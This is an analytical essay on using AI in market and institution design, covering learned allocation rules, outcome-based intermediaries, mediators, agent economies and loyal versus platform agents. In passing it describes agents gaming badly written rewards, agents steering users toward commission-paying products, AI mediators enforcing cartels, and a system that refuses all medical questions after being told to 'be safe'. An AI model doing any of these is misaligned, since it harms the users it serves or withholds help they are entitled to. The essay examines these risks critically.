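As in the 2025 study, the researchers derived a simpler rule from the AI system's behaviour. It mixes equal allocation, proportional allocation and letting the individual at the centre keep the pool's resources. The mix depends on how many connections that individual has and how well off the neighbourhood is. The rule lets poorly connected individuals keep more of their own pool and divides prosperous pools around well-connected individuals more equally. It generalised better than the AI planner across all the new networks taken together.

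The AI system also needed examples to imitate. Without them, none of eight training runs got cooperation above 90%. When the researchers had it start by imitating equal allocation, proportional allocation and the simple rule from 2025, seven of eight runs succeeded. So the AI system improved on rules people had already written, rather than discovering a good one from scratch.

Since no people took part, the study can't show whether anyone would accept a rule that treats them differently because of their position in a network. But together with the 2025 experiment, it is fairly good evidence for using AI to search for rules and then adopting a simpler version, which was easier to explain in both studies and worked better under new conditions in the second.

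### Starting from a stated value

Another line of research starts with a list of values, which Democratic AI does not use, and builds rules to serve them. In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues apply this approach to *online institutions*, systems in which people and software agents interact under rules that the system enforces. Their examples include Uber and Amazon.

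They limit themselves to such systems because the problem is easier there. Every action passes through the system's interface, so designers can block actions, record them and measure the results. The work then has two parts, building the values into the system and checking whether the system serves them.

Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, describe how to do this, with a city's traffic system as an example:

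1. The owner, the builders and the users agree on a list of values, such as safety and smooth traffic.
2. They translate each value into things they can observe, such as the number and severity of accidents, or average speed on certain routes at peak times.
3. They choose a scoring function and a target for each one.
4. They pick tools to reach the targets, such as traffic rules, sensors, information for drivers or incentives for car makers.
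5. They measure the results and combine the scores to judge how well the system serves the values.

This makes a value a measurable property of outcomes, so a computer can search for the rules that score best. The investment game shows how this might work and what could go wrong. Suppose the chosen value is equality, measured by the Gini coefficient of what the four players have at the end of a round. If everyone gives half, proportional shares leave the coefficient at 0.375, while equal shares cut it to 0.14. A search that treated contributions as fixed would choose equal shares.

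But contributions fall under equal shares. If everyone eventually stops giving, the players keep their original 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and the coefficient returns to 0.375. The outcome is then no more equal than under proportional shares, and everyone is poorer. The search therefore needs a realistic model of how people respond, which Democratic AI learned from data.

Stating values lets people argue about them before anyone builds the system. People who lose a vote between two referees don't learn from it what the winning rule is for. Noriega and Plaza ask only for an observable way to measure how well a system serves its values, not a proof that it does. That seems sensible, since nobody could prove much about a system full of people who make their own decisions.

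The approach relies on the parties reaching a consensus, which the studies of kidney patients and energy policy suggest can be hard. An owner who pays for the system also has more influence than a user who can only leave it. The scores are proxies, so they can improve for the wrong reasons. For example, if a city made its streets so unpleasant that people stopped cycling, accidents would fall and a safety score based on them would go up.

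The interface can also hide harm. Noriega and colleagues want an online institution to accept only information that it requests or permits. This protects it from tampering, but people who never use the system can't report harm unless the designers thought to ask them. Residents count as users in the traffic example, but the neighbours of a short-term rental usually don't count as users of the rental platform.

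### From an £8 game to a market

Players in the 2022 experiment came from the UK and the US and earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. The computer assigned the rich and poor roles at random. People who believe they have earned their money may resent redistribution more than players who were given the rich role by chance.

The rule also relied on exact information about how many coins each player had. A real tax office or platform has to find this out, and a rule that favours the poor gives people a reason to look poor. Suppose the rich player under the fraction rule could pass for someone with 2 coins, giving 1 and keeping the other 9. If the others give half, all four players get back 1.6. The rich player ends up with 10.6 coins instead of 8.2, and each poor player with 2.6 instead of 4.2. No player in the experiment could do this, so we can't tell from their votes how the rule would fare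 if players could hide coins.

The participants also couldn't talk to each other, open a second account, leave for a rival platform or lobby for a different rule. In a market, large sellers would do all of these if it were profitable. They could also use AI agents to test the rule far more often than a person could in ten rounds. An obvious thing to look for would be a sharp threshold, such as the one near half in the AI's rule.

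Higher stakes don't necessarily make the learned rules worse than existing ones, which people can also game. Researchers can find out by testing the learned rules where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Koster and colleagues suggest auctions, recommendation algorithms, queues in amusement parks and rewards for contributing to online communities. Rewards in online communities are probably the closest of these to the platforms that cause the most concern. A community could try two reward rules for a few months each, publish both in plain language and let its members vote on which to keep.

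## Proposals for markets that pay for what people value

Most markets pay sellers for whatever customers buy or click on. Several proposals would change what sellers get paid for, who bargains with them or how they trade. Few have been tested outside a calculation or simulation, so the case for them rests mostly on argument.

### Paying for benefit instead of use

Edelman and colleagues propose *market intermediaries*, AI systems that buy on behalf of large groups of consumers. The intermediary negotiates with suppliers, measures how much each one helped the consumers by the consumers' own standards, and pays it accordingly. For example, a fitness company would earn money when its members stay healthy and energetic, rather than when they forget to cancel their memberships.

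Suppose a company could build either of two versions of an app for keeping in touch with friends, and 1,000 people will use whichever it builds. The sticky version holds attention well, so people pay for 10 months on average. The helpful version gets people to meet, after which some no longer need the app, so people pay for 7 months on average.

| | Sticky version | Helpful version |
|---|---|---|
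| Users who feel closer to their friends after a year | 300 | 600 |
| Income from a subscription of $10 a month | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Income from $30 per user plus $100 for each who benefits | $60,000 | $90,000 |

The company earns more from the sticky version under a subscription but more from the helpful one under the outcome contract, which also costs users as a group less than they would have paid for the sticky version. A single customer could hardly negotiate such a contract or check the results. Edelman and colleagues think AI could make complex benefits cheap enough to assess, while the group's size gives users bargaining power.

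The $100 bonus turns the survey answer into a target. An app could earn another $20,000 by flattering 200 more users into believing that their friendships have improved. The company could also look for customers who would have grown closer to their friends anyway, such as students settling into a new city.

The intermediary can deal with the second trick by giving some people the app a year later than others and comparing the two groups. If 200 out of 1,000 people without the app grow closer to their friends anyway, the sticky version helped only 100 people and the helpful version helped 400. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two versions apart.

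Flattery is harder to catch, because it affects only the people who have the app. The intermediary could also ask those people's friends, though suppliers would eventually learn to influence them too. The intermediary also needs an incentive to check for inflated results. If it keeps a percentage of what it pays out, it benefits from them along with the supplier, so a flat fee from each member would be safer.

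A smaller bonus would also help. If the contract pays $70 per user plus $20 for each who benefits, the helpful version still earns more ($82,000 to $76,000), and flattering 200 users brings in only $4,000. Most of the improvement in this example comes from no longer paying by the month, so the bonus only has to cover any extra cost of building the helpful version. A smaller bonus also reduces the supplier's risk, since friendships depend on many things an app can't control. Edelman and colleagues leave open how buyers and suppliers should share that risk.

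### What health care suggests

Some industries already use outcome-based payment. In a draft on market intermediaries, the Meaning Alignment Institute, where Edelman works, cites aircraft maintenance, cloud computing and health care. Airlines pay maintenance companies according to whether planes can fly on schedule, and cloud providers' pay depends on whether their servers stay up. Both sides can verify these outcomes, and the supplier largely controls them.

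Health care is a closer but less encouraging comparison. *Capitation*, which pays a provider a fixed sum per patient, rewards low costs, although the draft lists it as a payment for health outcomes. A provider can lower costs by keeping patients healthy, but also by treating them less or by attracting healthy patients.

To discourage private insurers from avoiding sicker people, the US Medicare programme pays them more for members with more serious diagnoses. This also gave insurers an incentive to record more diagnoses, and they have responded by recording more than doctors in traditional Medicare do for similar patients.

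Defenders of intermediaries can fairly reply that subscriptions and engagement reward benefit even less directly. A flawed measure of benefit might still be an improvement, as long as the gains outweigh the burden of measuring it. The institute's draft outlines an experiment with 200 participants that could begin to test this, but reports no results.

Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on economic activity that does nothing for people or harms them, such as zero-sum speculation or addictive products. Such taxes wouldn't require a contract for every service, but a tax office would have to decide which products are addictive, and companies would have a lot of money at stake in that decision.

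### How to write the values down

Whoever writes the contract for the friendship app has to define "closer". Edelman and colleagues argue that the two usual ways of representing values are inadequate for this.

A list of preferences records that someone prefers A to B, but not why. It can't represent that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible. Economists sometimes exclude choices that people make when they are addicted or badly informed, but they can't identify those choices from a preference ranking alone. Even asking about preferences requires some prior idea of what people value. For example, to find out whether someone cares about integrity, you have to know that it would help to ask them to choose between telling the truth and being kind.

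The other is plain text, such as an instruction to an AI system to "be helpful". If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the system could give them, refuse, or explain the ideas instead, and each is helpful in some sense. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong might make the system refuse all medical questions. Text can also mix a person's values with political slogans, or with suggestions from the AI system that the person merely accepted.

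Edelman and colleagues instead want *thick models of value*, which are structured representations that limit what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another. They compare these models to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not what someone says with it. A model could exclude anything that is only a means to an end, as moral graph elicitation does, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. For example, respect for the other person may improve on honesty and tact by explaining when each should take priority if they conflict.

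For the friendship app, such a model might record that a user wants conversations in which friends tell each other what is really going on. It would treat meeting in person as a means to those conversations and wouldn't include minutes spent on the app. The contract could then pay for the conversations, if the intermediary can find out about them without reading private messages.

One objection is that good language models already interpret plain text sensibly. Most would probably help the student with the ideas and leave the exam to her, without a formal model of helpfulness. Legal systems also work with text. Edelman and colleagues reply that law has precedents and procedures for interpreting it, but a designer could give those to a language model as text too.

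The better argument for structure is that people can inspect it before anyone pays. A supplier will look for the most profitable interpretation of "closer", and a vague contract allows more interpretations. But a supplier can also see from a precise model exactly what it can neglect.

The grammar isn't entirely neutral either. The paper gives acquiring wealth as an example of something merely instrumental that a model might leave out, but wealth was one of the 19 basic values in the slider experiments. Someone who sincerely wants to be rich could reasonably complain that the grammar restricts which values they can express.

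Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A useful test would be to represent the same people's values in all three ways and see which best predicts the choices they still endorse a year later.

### A mediator that cooperates only if both sides use it

An intermediary acts for buyers, while a *mediator* serves all the parties to an interaction. Game theorists have shown that a mediator can sometimes make cooperation an equilibrium without changing what anybody wants.

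The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two rival companies each decide whether to limit their advertising (cooperate) or advertise heavily (defect). If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other company does, each does better by defecting, so both defect and get 1.

Each company can now hand its decision to a software mediator with a published rule. The mediator cooperates for both companies if both delegate, and defects for a company that delegates alone. The table shows the payoffs, with company A's first.

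| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

When both companies delegate, one that withdraws and defects gets 1 instead of 3, so neither wants to leave. Delegating is never worse than defecting, but it is still an equilibrium for both to defect, because a company gains nothing by being the only one to delegate. The arrangement works only if the mediator actually controls the decision, since a company that delegates and then advertises through a subsidiary would get 5 instead of 3.

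Sellers could use the same device to run a cartel. In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, delegation would also be an equilibrium if the mediator charged the monopoly price when both sellers delegated and the competitive price otherwise. The sellers would gain at their customers' expense. The lawsuits against RealPage alleged a very similar hub-and-spoke arrangement.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) applies mediation to an earlier decision, the choice of AI agent. How well an agent does depends on the agents it meets, so people can end up making choices that are bad for everyone. The paper describes several ways to change this, including payments, recommendations and bans on certain tools.

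In one of its examples, a mediator gets two parties to coordinate by promising a payment it never has to make. The parties must each choose the format in which their agents will communicate, either ordinary language or a structured code. If both choose language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose code, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to either party if it chooses language and the other chooses code. That party would then get 6, which is more than the 3 or 5 it would get by also choosing code. Language is therefore the better choice whatever the other party does, so both choose it and the mediator owes nothing. The promise works only if the parties believe the mediator could pay.

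Madmon and Tennenholtz also use data from earlier bargaining experiments between language models. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to negotiate for them. Without any intervention, they would pick two Claude models, for a combined payoff of 0.073. If the platform allowed only certain Gemini models, the combined payoff would be about 11% higher. If it recommended pairs of models and gave vouchers to people who followed the advice, the combined payoff would rise by about 30%. The vouchers would cost roughly a third of the gain.

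These are calculations from average payoffs, and nobody has tested the vouchers on real people. The effect of the restriction to Gemini also depends on which Gemini models are included. Adding one older model to the calculation introduced a worse equilibrium, with a lower total than if the platform had done nothing. A platform that sells its own models would also have an obvious interest in such a restriction.

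Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that mediation can hurt outsiders. They suggest adding affected outsiders to the model as players. That would reveal the cartel's harm to its customers, but only if the modeler thinks to include them.

### Equal budgets and public missions

If AI agents trade with each other on a large scale, designers could give them a market of their own, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call a *sandbox economy* in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, want some separation between this market and the human economy. They worry about events like the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused share prices to collapse suddenly.

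A separate market could also have its own currency. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, where everyone starts with the same budget and bids for resources. The result is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money than their own (the *envy test*).

Suppose Lena and Omar each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for two holiday flats. The beach flat is worth 70 credits to Lena and 55 to Omar, while the city flat is worth 30 to her and 45 to him. If the prices settle at 50 for the beach flat and 30 for the city flat, Lena takes the beach flat and Omar the city flat. Adding the flat's value to her leftover credits, Lena has 70 + 50 = 120, and would have 30 + 70 = 100 in Omar's position. Omar has 45 + 70 = 115, and would have 55 + 50 = 105 in Lena's, so neither envies the other. In an ordinary market, a rich Omar could have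 outbid Lena for the beach flat because the money would matter little to him.

People with equal budgets could still get unequal results if some have better agents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with a stronger model got better prices, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that better agents may bid more cleverly. People without an agent would have no say. Someone could also claim several budgets under false names, so Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that each account belongs to a different person.

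If people can sell their credits for ordinary money, those who need cash will sell and the rich will buy, so the budgets won't stay equal. If they can't sell them, the equality covers only what credits can buy in the sandbox. That might be enough for allocating computing time or appointments at a public office, but it wouldn't do much about inequality in general.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose *mission economies*, in which agents earn credits for helping with a public goal such as reducing plastic pollution. An agent that delivers a result would share its credits with the agents whose work it used, and those agents would share theirs with the agents that helped them. This would reward useful specialists that never deal with the public.

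Governments have already tried mission-oriented policies without AI. The paper lists common criticisms of them, such as governments picking winners in advance and progress on one goal harming another. It proposes paying for outcomes and leaving the choice of solution open. But an agent that earns credits for every tonne of plastic it removes from rivers can earn more when rivers contain more plastic. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents may exploit a badly written reward, and hope that markets will let people adjust rewards quickly. As with the periodic reviews in the omitted-attribute model, these adjustments work only if people notice the problem before the agents have done much damage.

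The evidence so far consists of early studies of auctions with self-contained credits. Tomašev and colleagues report that such auctions can produce good outcomes if agents consider what they give up later by spending a credit now.

### Removing the reward for speed

Financial markets offer a simpler example of how a rule can create a bad incentive. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, taking the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest order. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that this rule makes tiny differences in timing extremely valuable.

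Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at 100.05, and public news then raises its value to 101. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while ten other firms try to buy at the old price. If all eleven are equally fast, the dealer has a 1 in 11 chance of cancelling in time, and otherwise loses 0.95. Dealers charge ordinary investors more to cover these losses. Every firm also has a reason to buy faster equipment, although nobody gains an advantage if they all do.

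*Frequent batch auctions* collect all the orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treat them as simultaneous. The dealer usually has time to cancel. If the dealer doesn't, the ten buyers compete on price, which pushes the price towards 101. Being a ten-thousandth of a second faster matters only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), cited by Inverso and colleagues, measured the cost of the speed race using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. They found about one race a minute for each large company's shares, and these races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that the races cost investors about half a penny per £100 traded, or around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, and that a market design that removed them would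 cut what investors pay for liquidity by about 17%.

Inverso and colleagues point out that prices move less continuously under batch auctions. That seems a small loss if the auctions run every tenth of a second. A bigger obstacle is that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, so few of them have much reason to end the race for speed. Regulators may have to require batch auctions or at least make them attractive to exchanges.

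Batch auctions also solve only one problem, the reward for speed. AI traders that have learned to trade too cautiously, as in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, could still do so in a batch auction. But the idea might work well outside finance. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, shopping agents favoured whichever business answered first. A platform could collect offers for a minute and show them all at once in random order, which would remove the reward for answering quickly even if the agents kept this bias.

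### Whose side the agent is on

An agent can also distort a market by serving its provider instead of its user. Suppose two pairs of headphones are equally good. One costs $80, and the other costs $100 and pays the agent's provider a 15% commission. If the user buys the expensive pair on the agent's recommendation, the provider earns $15 and the user spends $20 more than necessary. If the provider charges users a subscription instead of taking commissions, it has no such reason to steer them.

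Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect most people to end up with *platform agents*, which serve the platforms that control them. They expect this because platforms already have the users and their data, and because people would find it hard to leave an agent that has learned about them for years. They argue for *agent advocates*, which act only for the user and run on the user's own device or a private server. Such an agent could collect posts from several social networks without the ads, or move a purchase to another shop when a platform raises its fees.

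The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), shares some of these worries. On 9 March 2026 it published a report on AI agents, along with guidance for businesses. According to National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*, the CMA is concerned that companies might design agents to steer users towards what benefits the company, or have commercial reasons to do so. It also worries that companies which control AI models or operating systems might favour their own agents.

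On 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announced that four UK regulators, including the CMA, were preparing for wider use of personal agents. On 24 November, Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The CMA (2026) responded the same day that existing consumer law applies to such products, so companies must treat people fairly and must not mislead them or leave out key information. Black's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* explains that the CMA's new powers to enforce consumer law directly also cover what AI agents do.

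These rules should work against an agent that lies about a commission, but they will be harder to apply to one that ranks a partner's product slightly too high in thousands of conversations. Project Deal suggests that users are unlikely to notice or complain. The CMA may have to test agents itself, for example by giving them identical shopping tasks with and without a commission at stake.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the makers of agent advocates would face the same temptation to earn money from steering users, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues add in *The Coasean Singularity?* that a platform's own agent may work better on that platform because it has more data and closer access to the platform's systems. Platforms can also block outside agents.

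Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents make it easier to switch services, because an agent can deal with several at once and spare its user the effort. They want governments to support open AI models that no platform controls, set common technical standards, and stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. These measures seem useful even if perfect loyalty is impossible, because a provider has less room to mistreat users who can easily leave.

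A perfectly loyal agent can still harm other people. If every job seeker's agent sends a hundred tailored applications, employers will be flooded, as has already happened on Freelancer.com. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms will start charging for such actions. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets sites charge AI agents for visiting their pages. Charges make owners pay for some of the harm their agents do to others, but they also give richer users more access.

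### Rankings too long for people to write

Shahidi and colleagues are more optimistic about what agents could do for market design. Many good mechanisms need more information than people are willing to provide. Deferred acceptance, for example, which matches pupils to schools, could also match workers to jobs, but it works best when everybody ranks all their options. Ranking 1,000 jobs by comparing two at a time takes at least 8,500 comparisons, or about 12 hours at five seconds each. An agent could instead read a paragraph about what someone wants and produce the whole list.

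An AI agent might also detect preferences its user hasn't mentioned. If a house buyer keeps choosing homes with large windows near parks, the agent could ask whether natural light and green space matter to her. Agents could also ask questions that their users would find awkward to ask themselves. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions from it. If all applicants' agents routinely ask every permitted question, the employer learns nothing about any one applicant from the questions.

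The main risk is that the agent infers the wrong ranking. Shahidi and colleagues note that small errors matter more when preferences have many dimensions. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. It would make sense to try the new mechanisms first in simple cases like the seller's.

An imperfect ranking could still be better than the current method. Many matching platforms recommend the same popular options to everyone, so some people get far too many offers and others get none. But making it easier to compare options doesn't always have the expected effect. Many economists expected online price comparison to make sellers charge nearly the same price for the same thing, and this largely didn't happen. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, consider the overall effect of AI agents on welfare an open question.

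### Do markets need a theory of values?

Some critics would reject the idea of correcting a market's reward at all, because a market as a whole has no *objective function*, or quantity to maximise. It has only players with their own aims, and the outcome is an equilibrium between them. If a designer changes one player's reward, the others respond, and the result may be quite different from what the designer intended. In Pinter's model, for example, better checking of all AI agents raises wages, which brings back some of the misbehaviour.

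This is a good reason not to treat an economy like one large recommender system. But many AI-mediated systems contain an objective that somebody chose, such as the formula that ranks a feed. Even where no such formula exists, people can change the rules that players act under. Inverso and colleagues compare a market to chess, where the rules determine which moves are possible. The same selfish traders could take part in continuous trading or batch auctions, but only continuous trading gives them much reason to race each other.

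A market's rules can affect its results more than its traders do. Inverso and colleagues cite a 1993 simulation by the economists Gode and Sunder, in which traders with no goals made random offers, limited only by a ban on trading at a loss. The market still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

That result also supports another objection, that designers can produce good equilibria without any theory of what people value. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way. If a fraud brings in $100 and the chance of being caught is 10%, a fine of more than $1,000 makes it unprofitable, and the court doesn't need to understand the offender's character. Similarly, designing a batch auction requires no account of a meaningful life, and the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma needs only the payoffs in the table.

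The objection is largely right about how to make a rule work once someone has decided what the rule is for, but it is less convincing about how to make that decision. Becker's fine depends on a legislature having defined fraud and a court being able to recognise it. Defining and recognising the target is manageable for fraud, or for software that passes or fails a test. It is much harder for an app that promises to bring friends closer, because the parties have to agree on what success means before anyone can set a payment or a fine.

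Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the players' payoffs don't show whether their cooperation should be encouraged. Two companies can face the same payoffs whether they are agreeing to stop an advertising war or to overcharge their customers. An AI mediator given only those payoffs would carry out either agreement equally well. To tell the agreements apart, a designer has to decide whose losses count. That doesn't require a full theory of values, and most people would probably agree that the customers' losses count.
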